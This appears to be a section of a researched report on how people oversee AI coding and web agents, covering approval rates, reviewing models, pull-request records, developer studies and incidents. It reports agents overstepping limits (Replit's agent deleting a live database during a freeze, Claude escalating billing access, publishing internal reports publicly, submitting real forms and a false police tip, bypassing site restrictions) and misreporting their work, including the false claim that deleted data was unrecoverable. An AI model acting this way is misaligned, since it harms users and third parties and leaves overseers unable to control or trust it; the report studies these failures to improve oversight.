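Records from Anthropic's API, which other companies use to build agents, are consistent with people approving fewer individual steps as work gets more complex. A model estimated that a person was involved in 87% of tool calls (single uses of a tool) on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model sometimes counted human involvement where there was none.

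Nearly half of those calls were for software engineering, where people can test a result and compare versions before release. Anthropic expects a slower or different shift in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

### Who stops the work, and why

Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for stopping in samples of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. These were the most common.

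| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
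| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The interruption rate is a poor measure of how often people catch mistakes. Some users stopped the agent because they already had what they needed, or because they wanted to run the tests themselves. Similarly, the designers using CLEO often stepped in for reasons other than poor work. The listed reasons also cover only 68% of interruptions.

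On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it. This suggests that the agent has some sense of when it is unsure, but Anthropic accepts that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments. For example, an agent on the payment job could ask which of two retry libraries the developer prefers and never mention timeouts, and its question would still count as a request for clarification.

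Baumann and colleagues found the reverse in their data, which runs to September 2026. Claude Code stopped to ask in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Their volunteers may work differently from Claude Code's users as a whole. The researchers also appear to count only uses of the agent's built-in question tool, which would miss a question typed at the end of an ordinary reply. Until someone applies one definition to both datasets, nobody can say whether the agent or the user generally stops the work more often. Auto mode, the default for many users since August, discourages clarifying questions, so the agent may now ask less than either dataset suggests.

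In the same data, users often interrupted just as the agent finished planning. The tool call that ends plan mode made up 0.1% of all calls, but it was the last call in 14.7% of interrupted turns. This may be partly because plan mode stops and waits for an answer, which gives people an easy moment to object.

### Permission prompts and plans

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. The company takes the high approval rate for prompts as a sign that many people approve by reflex. That may be right, but careful users would also approve most prompts if most of the requests were safe.

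A short calculation shows why the rate can't settle the matter. Let u be the share of requests that the user wouldn't want, and let d, as before, be the share of unwanted actions that the reviewer stops. If the reviewer approves everything that is wanted, then:

share of requests refused = u × d = 0.03

Many pairs of values give that result. These three are illustrative.

| Share of unwanted actions the reviewer stops (d) | Share of requests that are unwanted (u) | Unwanted actions approved per 1,000 requests |
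|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 3% | 0 |
| 0.50 | 6% | 30 |
| 0.15 | 20% | 170 |

The last reviewer does about as well as the 1,053 paid testers did with dangerous commands, but this case requires a fifth of ordinary requests to be unwanted, which is hard to believe. Planted commands can reveal d, but the approval log contains only the product of d and the share of requests that are unwanted.

The 39% shows that people don't accept whatever the agent proposes. A plan presents one decision about the direction of the work, which users can compare with what they want. But rejecting a plan is also how users comment on it, so a developer who wants a function renamed and one who has spotted the double charge may both count as rejecting the plan. People who use plan mode may also be the ones who most want to discuss the work.

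Many actions never trigger a permission prompt. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass-permissions mode, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's terminal users had written a rule that allows certain shell commands. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which is almost as broad as allowing everything. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had also allowed every command beginning with "python".

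The 25% figure reflects only which setting was used and doesn't show how many of those sessions ran on isolated machines, where Anthropic considers the mode acceptable. All these figures also predate auto mode becoming the default, and some people who used to bypass the checks have probably moved to it since.

### Actions that never reach a person

A reviewing model reduces prompts much further. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI:

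- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval.
- 720 needed to go beyond it, so the reviewing model checked them.
- The model approved 713 of those and refused seven.
- After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

Under manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. With the reviewing model, a person had to answer only one in every 240. The exact ratio depends on the work and on how the team has set up the sandbox.

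These counts measure how much work is left for people, but they are a poor measure of safety. The three actions that reached a user were the ones the model refused and Codex couldn't work around, and they may not be the three that most needed human judgement. On the payment job, both the faulty retry loop and the test run would be among the 9,280.

The snapshot also doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals a careful person would have refused. Real traffic contains too few dangerous actions to test this well, so OpenAI also used artificial cases. The model refused 90.3% of the cases where an agent overstepped, for example by weakening security or doing something irreversible.

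At a rate of seven refusals per 10,000 actions, a session of 150 actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one refusal if refusals were spread at random. According to Anthropic, about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto, which uses Claude Code's auto mode, included a blocked action. The two companies' systems differ, so the match is a coincidence, but it shows how much more common refusals seem when counted by session instead of by action.

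### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the harm done under manual approval and auto mode in real work. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. For example, deleting rows from a live database scored 7 for severity.

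Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those under manual approval contained harm of level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those under auto mode. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level tested.

Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they can't show which arrangement produces more harm overall. Anthropic's announcement doesn't say how often sessions were flagged under each arrangement. In this invented example, the safety systems flag auto-mode sessions three times as often as sessions under the other arrangement.

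| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 100 | 300 |
| Share of flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Expected number of such sessions | 6.3 | 7.2 |

Here auto mode does slightly more harm in total, despite its better percentage. If the systems flagged both kinds of session equally often, it would do much less harm.

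Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was still optional in May and June. People working on live databases may have preferred to approve each action, and their sessions would then have had more chances for serious harm no matter who reviewed the commands. The same problem affects Anthropic's figure that auto-mode users on its business plans complete about 25% more pull requests, because the most productive teams may have switched first.

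The experiment with paid testers is better evidence for the reviewing model, because the testers and the model judged the same commands. The flagged sessions provide evidence that serious unrequested harm happens in real use under both arrangements.

### Who starts a pull request and who merges it

A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a project, and the changes join the main code only when someone merges them. GitHub keeps a public record of each step for open projects. Chung and Hassan (2026) used this record in *Collaborator or Assistant?* to reconstruct 29,585 pull requests made with five coding tools.

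Agents started at least 96% of the requests made with Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot, while people started at least 95% of those made with OpenAI's tools and Claude Code. People did almost all the merging, whichever tool they used. Automated accounts made only 54 merges, or 0.24% of the total, and a person had reviewed the changes first in 33 of them. In the other 21, somebody may have set the project to merge automatically once the tests passed.

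Chung and Hassan count work as "started" by whichever account made the first commit, a saved change to the project's history. When a developer assigns a task to Copilot, the developer has taken the initiative, but the first commit is under Copilot's account. An agent on the developer's own computer may commit under the developer's name, so the developer gets the credit. Some of the difference between the tools may therefore come from whose account they use.

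The merge record is a better guide to who has authority, but it doesn't show how carefully they used it, because a thirty-second approval and a thorough review are logged as the same event. About 90% of Copilot requests went through a recorded review, while about three-quarters of those made with OpenAI's tools skipped that stage. Project rules probably explain some of this gap, since it partly reversed in 34 projects that used both kinds of tool, although the difference in who started the work remained. More than 90% of the requests date from April to September 2025, so habits may have changed since.

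More recent records suggest that people often do little between the start of a task and the merge. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,581 Copilot pull requests and found no human intervention in 58%. When developers did intervene, the median was two rounds of exchange, often over small requests. The 58% may include pull requests that developers read in full without finding anything to change, as well as ones they never read.

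### What session logs leave out

Public collections of sessions let outsiders study how people work with agents without relying on a company's summary. The largest, *AgentLogs* (2026), contains 635,886 sessions from 40,565 projects, nearly all of them with Copilot's cloud agent. *AgentLogs* criticises SWE-chat, another collection, for over-representing successful work. Developers have to install a logging tool and save its records along with their code, so a session may never enter the SWE-chat dataset if the developer gives up and throws the work away. In the SWE-chat paper, Baumann and colleagues acknowledge this and report that about 16% of their sessions come from the logging tool's own project.

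Subject to those limits, their data show a lot of correction. About 59% of the code that agents wrote ended up in a commit, and in the Claude Code sessions users pushed back on about 46% of prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. The commit figure comes from comparing files, while the pushback figure depends on a model that agreed with human judges on whether a message was pushback in 79 of 100 test cases.

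When agents wrote at least 99% of the committed code, people kept 65% of the agents' output, compared with 56% when people and agents both contributed. The higher rate doesn't necessarily mean the code was better, because an automatic scanner found about three times as many new security weaknesses per line in the agent-written commits. The two groups of commits may have involved different work, but people may also have kept more code because they checked it less.

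Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from SWE-chat. They counted a failure only when the developer objected to it in the conversation, and found 16,118 failures. Agents broke an explicit instruction in 38% of these, misread what the developer wanted in 27% and misreported their own work in 23%; some failures fit more than one group. About 90% only wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust. Eleven failures caused damage that was hard to reverse, mostly when an agent went beyond what the developer had authorised.

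The log showed how a failure ended in only 9% of cases. In 91% of those, the agent fixed the failure only after the developer objected. Much of this result comes from the method, which doesn't count mistakes that an agent fixes before anyone complains, so the figure is weak evidence that agents rarely correct themselves.

Faults that the developer never notices are also missing from usage records. Suppose the agent finishes the faulty retry loop, the shop's tests pass, and the developer thanks the agent and commits the code. Tang and colleagues' method would find no failure. The session could also qualify as a "verified success", the strictest measure in Anthropic's study of expertise, which accepts passing tests, a matching commit or the user's confirmation as evidence. The customer who paid twice would complain later to the shop's support desk.

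## Interviews, surveys and incident reports

Usage logs seldom show why people accept an agent's work. Researchers can find out by asking people or watching them work, and incident reports can show how one mistake led to another. This evidence helps explain how oversight fails and what people lack when they attempt it. It can't show how often oversight fails, because it comes from small groups, volunteers and cases that someone chose to publish.

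### Four kinds of oversight work

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes interviews held in July and August 2025 with 17 regular users of coding agents, most of them developers with at least seven years' experience. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The participants did four kinds of oversight work: setting limits before the agent started, planning with it, monitoring it, and reviewing what it produced. The interviewers asked about each stage in turn, so this division partly reflects their questions.

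People set limits by writing instruction files about the project, listing things the agent must never delete and adjusting how much it could do alone. One called the instruction file the most important asset in the arrangement, while another had barely changed the default settings. Several felt they had little real control no matter what they wrote. They also lacked information, for example about where an agent sent customer data, and one was using an agent that another team had set up.

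Dong, Sampath and colleagues (2025), in *From Correctness to Collaboration*, analysed instruction files from 91 projects at a global technology company. Their figures imply about 1,300 rules, or 14 to 15 per file. Many rules concerned code style and testing, but engineers also told agents to keep to the request, ask when unsure and get approval for a plan before carrying it out. The files show what engineers want from agents but don't show whether agents comply.

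When planning with an agent, the people Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed corrected its drafts, split the job into small parts and sometimes wrote the crucial lines themselves. One had learned to do this after leaving an agent alone on a project. The agent made an important technical decision in one place, then hours later made a different one elsewhere. The hard part of planning was knowing how much detail to give. Experienced developers take requirements such as security for granted, and don't always realise that they need to state them for the agent. On the payment job, the rule against charging twice is one such requirement.

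Few of them monitored an agent while it worked. They usually gave it small tasks that took a minute or less, so there was little to watch. Some took an unusually long run or conversation as a sign of trouble. Correcting the agent partway through often failed, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. Anthropic interprets its usage records as showing that experienced users move from approving each step to watching and interrupting. These accounts complicate that interpretation, because some experienced users may instead keep tasks short and check the work only when the agent has finished.

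The developers talked most about reviewing finished work. One read and approved every line of production code, because colleagues relied on the developer's knowledge of it when making decisions. Another was happy to let an agent "just run wild" on a prototype. Several found the agent's code harder to understand than their own, and there was a lot of it. If they asked for a correction, they felt they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else.

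To cope, they used four shortcuts. The last column applies each one to the payment job.

| Shortcut | Why people used it | How it could miss the double charge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the work by the plan | A plan is much shorter than the code | The agent follows a plan that already treats timeouts as failed payments |
| Treat passing tests as proof | Test results are quicker to read than code | No test simulates a lost confirmation |
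| Skim the code, summaries or explanations | There is too much to read closely | The retry loop looks normal, and nothing marks the missing identifier |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The person can't judge the answer | A developer new to payments accepts the agent's account of a timeout |

One person ran the same request through two agents and felt more confident when the agents agreed. Agreement helps if the agents make different mistakes, but both could easily make the same one, such as assuming that a timed-out payment never went through.

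Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That is fair, since nobody can read everything a fast agent writes. But the shortcuts all compare the agent's work with its own plan, tests or explanation, so none of them checks the work against a requirement the agent never had.

### Developers at work on real issues

People may describe their habits inaccurately, so it helps to watch them work. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) observed 19 professional developers from one company working on 33 open issues in public software projects they had already contributed to. Each session lasted about an hour. The developers used the coding tool Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which far more capable models have since replaced.

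Ten of the 17 developers who worked from a published issue gave the agent the whole description and asked for a solution. The others divided the issue into parts and checked each part before asking for the next. In both groups the agent wrote most of the code, while the developers did much of the testing and debugging. The developers wrote code by hand on only 14 issues, usually to edit the agent's suggestions.

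Developers resolved 16 of 29 issues, not counting four others that they dropped for unrelated reasons. Some ways of working were associated with much better results than others.

| What the developer did | Issues resolved when they did | Issues resolved when they didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the agent one part at a time | 83% | 38% |
| Supplied expert knowledge of the project | 14 of 22 | 2 of 7 |
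| Wrote some of the code by hand | 11 of 14 | 5 of 15 |
| Tested or debugged by hand | 10 of 19 | 6 of 10 |

In the first three rows, close collaboration is associated with success, but it may not be the cause. A developer who knows a project well can more easily divide up an issue, explain the project's conventions and write part of the answer, and might have solved the issue without working closely with the agent. The type of issue mattered too, since developers fixed all five faults that affected only the user interface but just five of 13 other bugs. A stronger model would probably also do better when given a whole issue at once, though it still wouldn't have access to conventions that nobody has written down.

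Kumar and colleagues counted an issue as resolved when the developer was satisfied with the code, even if it still needed some configuration or tests. Some of the 16 solutions may have contained a silent defect, since people who miss one rarely suspect it.

Unlike the people in the interviews, these developers watched the agent work after 84% of their prompts, and after 23% of prompts they made no other check. Most had never used Cursor, an observer was present, and they had agreed to think aloud, all of which would encourage them to watch.

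The developers had reason to watch the agent. It changed code after 38% of the prompts that hadn't asked for code changes, and ran commands after 10% of the prompts that hadn't asked for commands. Sometimes it had correctly guessed what the developer wanted next. But in one session it started new tests while the developer was reading a log, and the log disappeared. In another, it ran a long series of commands that damaged the software environment so badly that the developer gave up on the issue.

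Working at the same time as the agent was also awkward. One developer began writing part of a fix, and the agent wrote the same part. Others waited for the agent to finish. One of them could see it had gone wrong but feared interrupting it would break something. The stop button worked, but this developer didn't know what state the project would be in afterwards.

### Where developers refuse autonomy

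Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked Microsoft developers where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. They analysed written answers from 448 people. Three language models sorted 1,535 responses, each about one type of task, by the highest level of autonomy that the developer seemed willing to accept:

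1. AI has no part in the task.
2. AI makes suggestions, and the developer decides and does the work.
3. AI does the work, but the result takes effect only if the developer approves it.
4. AI decides and acts, and the developer may veto.
5. AI decides and acts alone.

About 74% of responses stopped at level 3 or below, 10% reached level 4, and 16% reached level 5. Two researchers checked the answers of 67 developers and agreed closely with the models.

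The classification still depends on what people happened to write. In one response placed at level 5, the writer hoped that a manager could specify tests and AI would handle them, but may have assumed that somebody would look at the results. The researchers also rounded down the roughly 8% of responses that fell between two levels, which may slightly inflate the 74%.

Developers' preferences depended heavily on the type of work. They typically accepted AI-written code and tests subject to approval, but wanted only suggestions for design and planning. They were most protective of a group of activities that included mentoring, learning and communication, for which Choudhuri and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.33 compared with programming. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If a hypothetical 30% of responses about programming accepted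 level 4 or 5, the odds would be 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 0.33 gives odds of 0.14 for the protected group, which corresponds to about 12% of responses.

Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI do the work, even when the work required approval. Those who identified strongly with a task were less willing to give up the final decision, while those who found it demanding were more willing. This last result is a little worrying, since mistakes in demanding tasks are often hard to spot. Developers with more AI experience and a higher tolerance for risk accepted more autonomy, but years of programming made no detectable difference.

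Together, the measured factors explained only about 7% of the variation in the answers. Accounting for each developer's general tendency to accept more or less autonomy raised this to 49%. Two developers facing the same task may therefore want quite different arrangements, for reasons the survey didn't measure. This favours letting people choose their own settings over guessing from their job or experience.

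The sample also leaves out most of the 8,000 developers invited. The researchers received 1,193 responses and discarded many of them, including 412 with nothing substantial in the written answers. People with strong views about AI may have been more likely to reply at length. People who say they want to approve everything also may not do so carefully, as the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts suggests.

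Mathematicians report a similar preference. *Lea* (Patel, Arturi and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey about formalisation, which means turning a proof into a form that a computer can check. Two-thirds of the students and researchers surveyed wanted to keep control of the overall strategy and delegate the mechanical work.

### Regret after a job done well

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) studied how people felt after an agent had acted, whereas people in these surveys described what they would allow. Twenty computer science undergraduates used OpenClaw, an agent that can handle files, send messages and run commands, for five everyday tasks. The tasks used invented documents and a test email account, and the students rated the agent from 1 to 5 after each one.

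| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which version of an assignment to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing a preview, and all 20 students mentioned this when asked what had been confusing or risky. Most thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", in which a person accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without explicit approval. One student admitted telling the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have paused first.

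That student had given permission before there was an email to read. Letting an agent send an email is different from approving its text, and a preview would have let the student do both. This difference also helps explain why Magentic-UI's users disliked confirming changes they had just requested, such as adding an item to a basket. Those changes were also easy to undo, whereas an email can't be recalled once a professor has read it.

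High stakes alone don't explain the result. Students could lose marks by submitting the wrong assignment, yet few wanted the agent to ask first during that task. The agent only recommended a file, which the student would still have to submit. The email, however, was irreversible and went to another person, who was also a professor. It also had the lowest success rating, so some of the distrust may have come from disappointment with the writing. Separating these explanations would require further tests, such as comparing an email the student could recall with one they couldn't.

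The students also disliked smaller surprises. In the scheduling task, eight of them objected that OpenClaw had saved a file without telling them. A message such as "saved the schedule in this folder" might have been enough, without another prompt.

### A deleted database

An agent's mistake can do damage before anyone catches it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Lemkin wrote publicly that the agent had deleted the application's live database during a freeze, when he had told it to change nothing without permission. It then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

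The first failure concerned authority. Lemkin had told the agent it did not have permission, but it still had the technical ability to delete the data. A separate live database that the agent could not access would have protected his data even if the agent ignored or forgot the freeze.

The second failure was that the agent wrongly told Lemkin the damage was permanent. Such a report can discourage users from repairing the damage just when they most need to take control. Dhanorkar and colleagues list the case among irreversible errors, although Lemkin did recover the data. A recovery screen that reads directly from the backup system would be more dependable than what the agent says.

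### Three near-misses

In its August 2026 post announcing the new default, Anthropic described three actions by Claude that auto mode's reviewing model had blocked inside the company.

| The situation | What Claude tried to do | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| An upload to an internal drive failed | Publish the same report on a public code-sharing site | The inferred goal: sharing the report mattered, but so did who could read it |
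| A session had been running for a long time | Stop processes across about 2,000 pods (units that run software on a group of computers) and delete training jobs using hundreds of processors | Probably authority, though Anthropic doesn't say what the user had requested |
| A user asked for read-only access to billing | Assign a role with full administrative control of the account | Authority: the role allowed far more than the user had requested |

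In the first case, the request probably seemed too simple to need a limit. "Put this on the internal drive" doesn't mention public websites, because a person would understand that the report was for colleagues. The agent seems to have kept the goal of making the report available but dropped the intended audience. When the first method failed, it should have asked before choosing a new destination. The reviewing model forced it to pause, and the user then decided what to do next.

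Anthropic says that in all three cases Claude either found a safer approach or consulted the user. The examples show that a separate check can return control at a useful moment. But Anthropic chose them to support a product decision, and a list of blocked actions can't include the harmful ones the reviewing model allowed.

### Forms that reached real offices

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published a report on unintended actions its models took on real websites during evaluations and internal use. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic described most of these actions as persistence, meaning Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In three cases involving online forms, Claude failed in different ways.

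In one evaluation, an unreleased model was supposed to use a practice copy of a government form. When the copy became unavailable, the model went to the real site and submitted the form there. It had wrongly inferred that the goal was to file an application, when the task was only to practise. It also had nobody to hand the problem back to during the run. Evaluations should give agents an acceptable way to stop without finishing, because otherwise an agent may treat any submission as better than none.

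In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had clear instructions to fill in a form but stop before the final submission. It submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. The instruction set the right limit, but following it depended on the model recognising which click was final. Software that blocked every submission would have enforced the limit without relying on the model's guess.

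In the third case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen webpages when it sent Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved homicide, with an invented sighting of a suspect. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. If so, it mistakenly treated a real form as an exercise and assumed it could submit the form because its instructions didn't forbid it.

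Claude sent the police a false tip on 18 July. The police system marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic didn't discover the submission until 28 September, 72 days later. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on 8 October, after completing its technical checks. The police called the delay unacceptable. The submission was on record all along, but the record didn't reach anyone who could act on it. A same-day message to the police could at least have withdrawn the claim.

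Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the cases minimal. The cases also don't show how often agents fail. ITmedia notes that the company runs evaluation tasks hundreds or thousands of times, partly to find rare behaviour, so a handful of published cases could come from a very large number of runs. No user was watching these runs, so they are evidence of what an agent may do unattended but can't be used to judge how well people supervise one.

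Anthropic has cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring work. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, the company is also fixing or removing training tasks that reward models for getting around restrictions. In its tests, its automatic detection and blocking tools stopped every reported case. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like.
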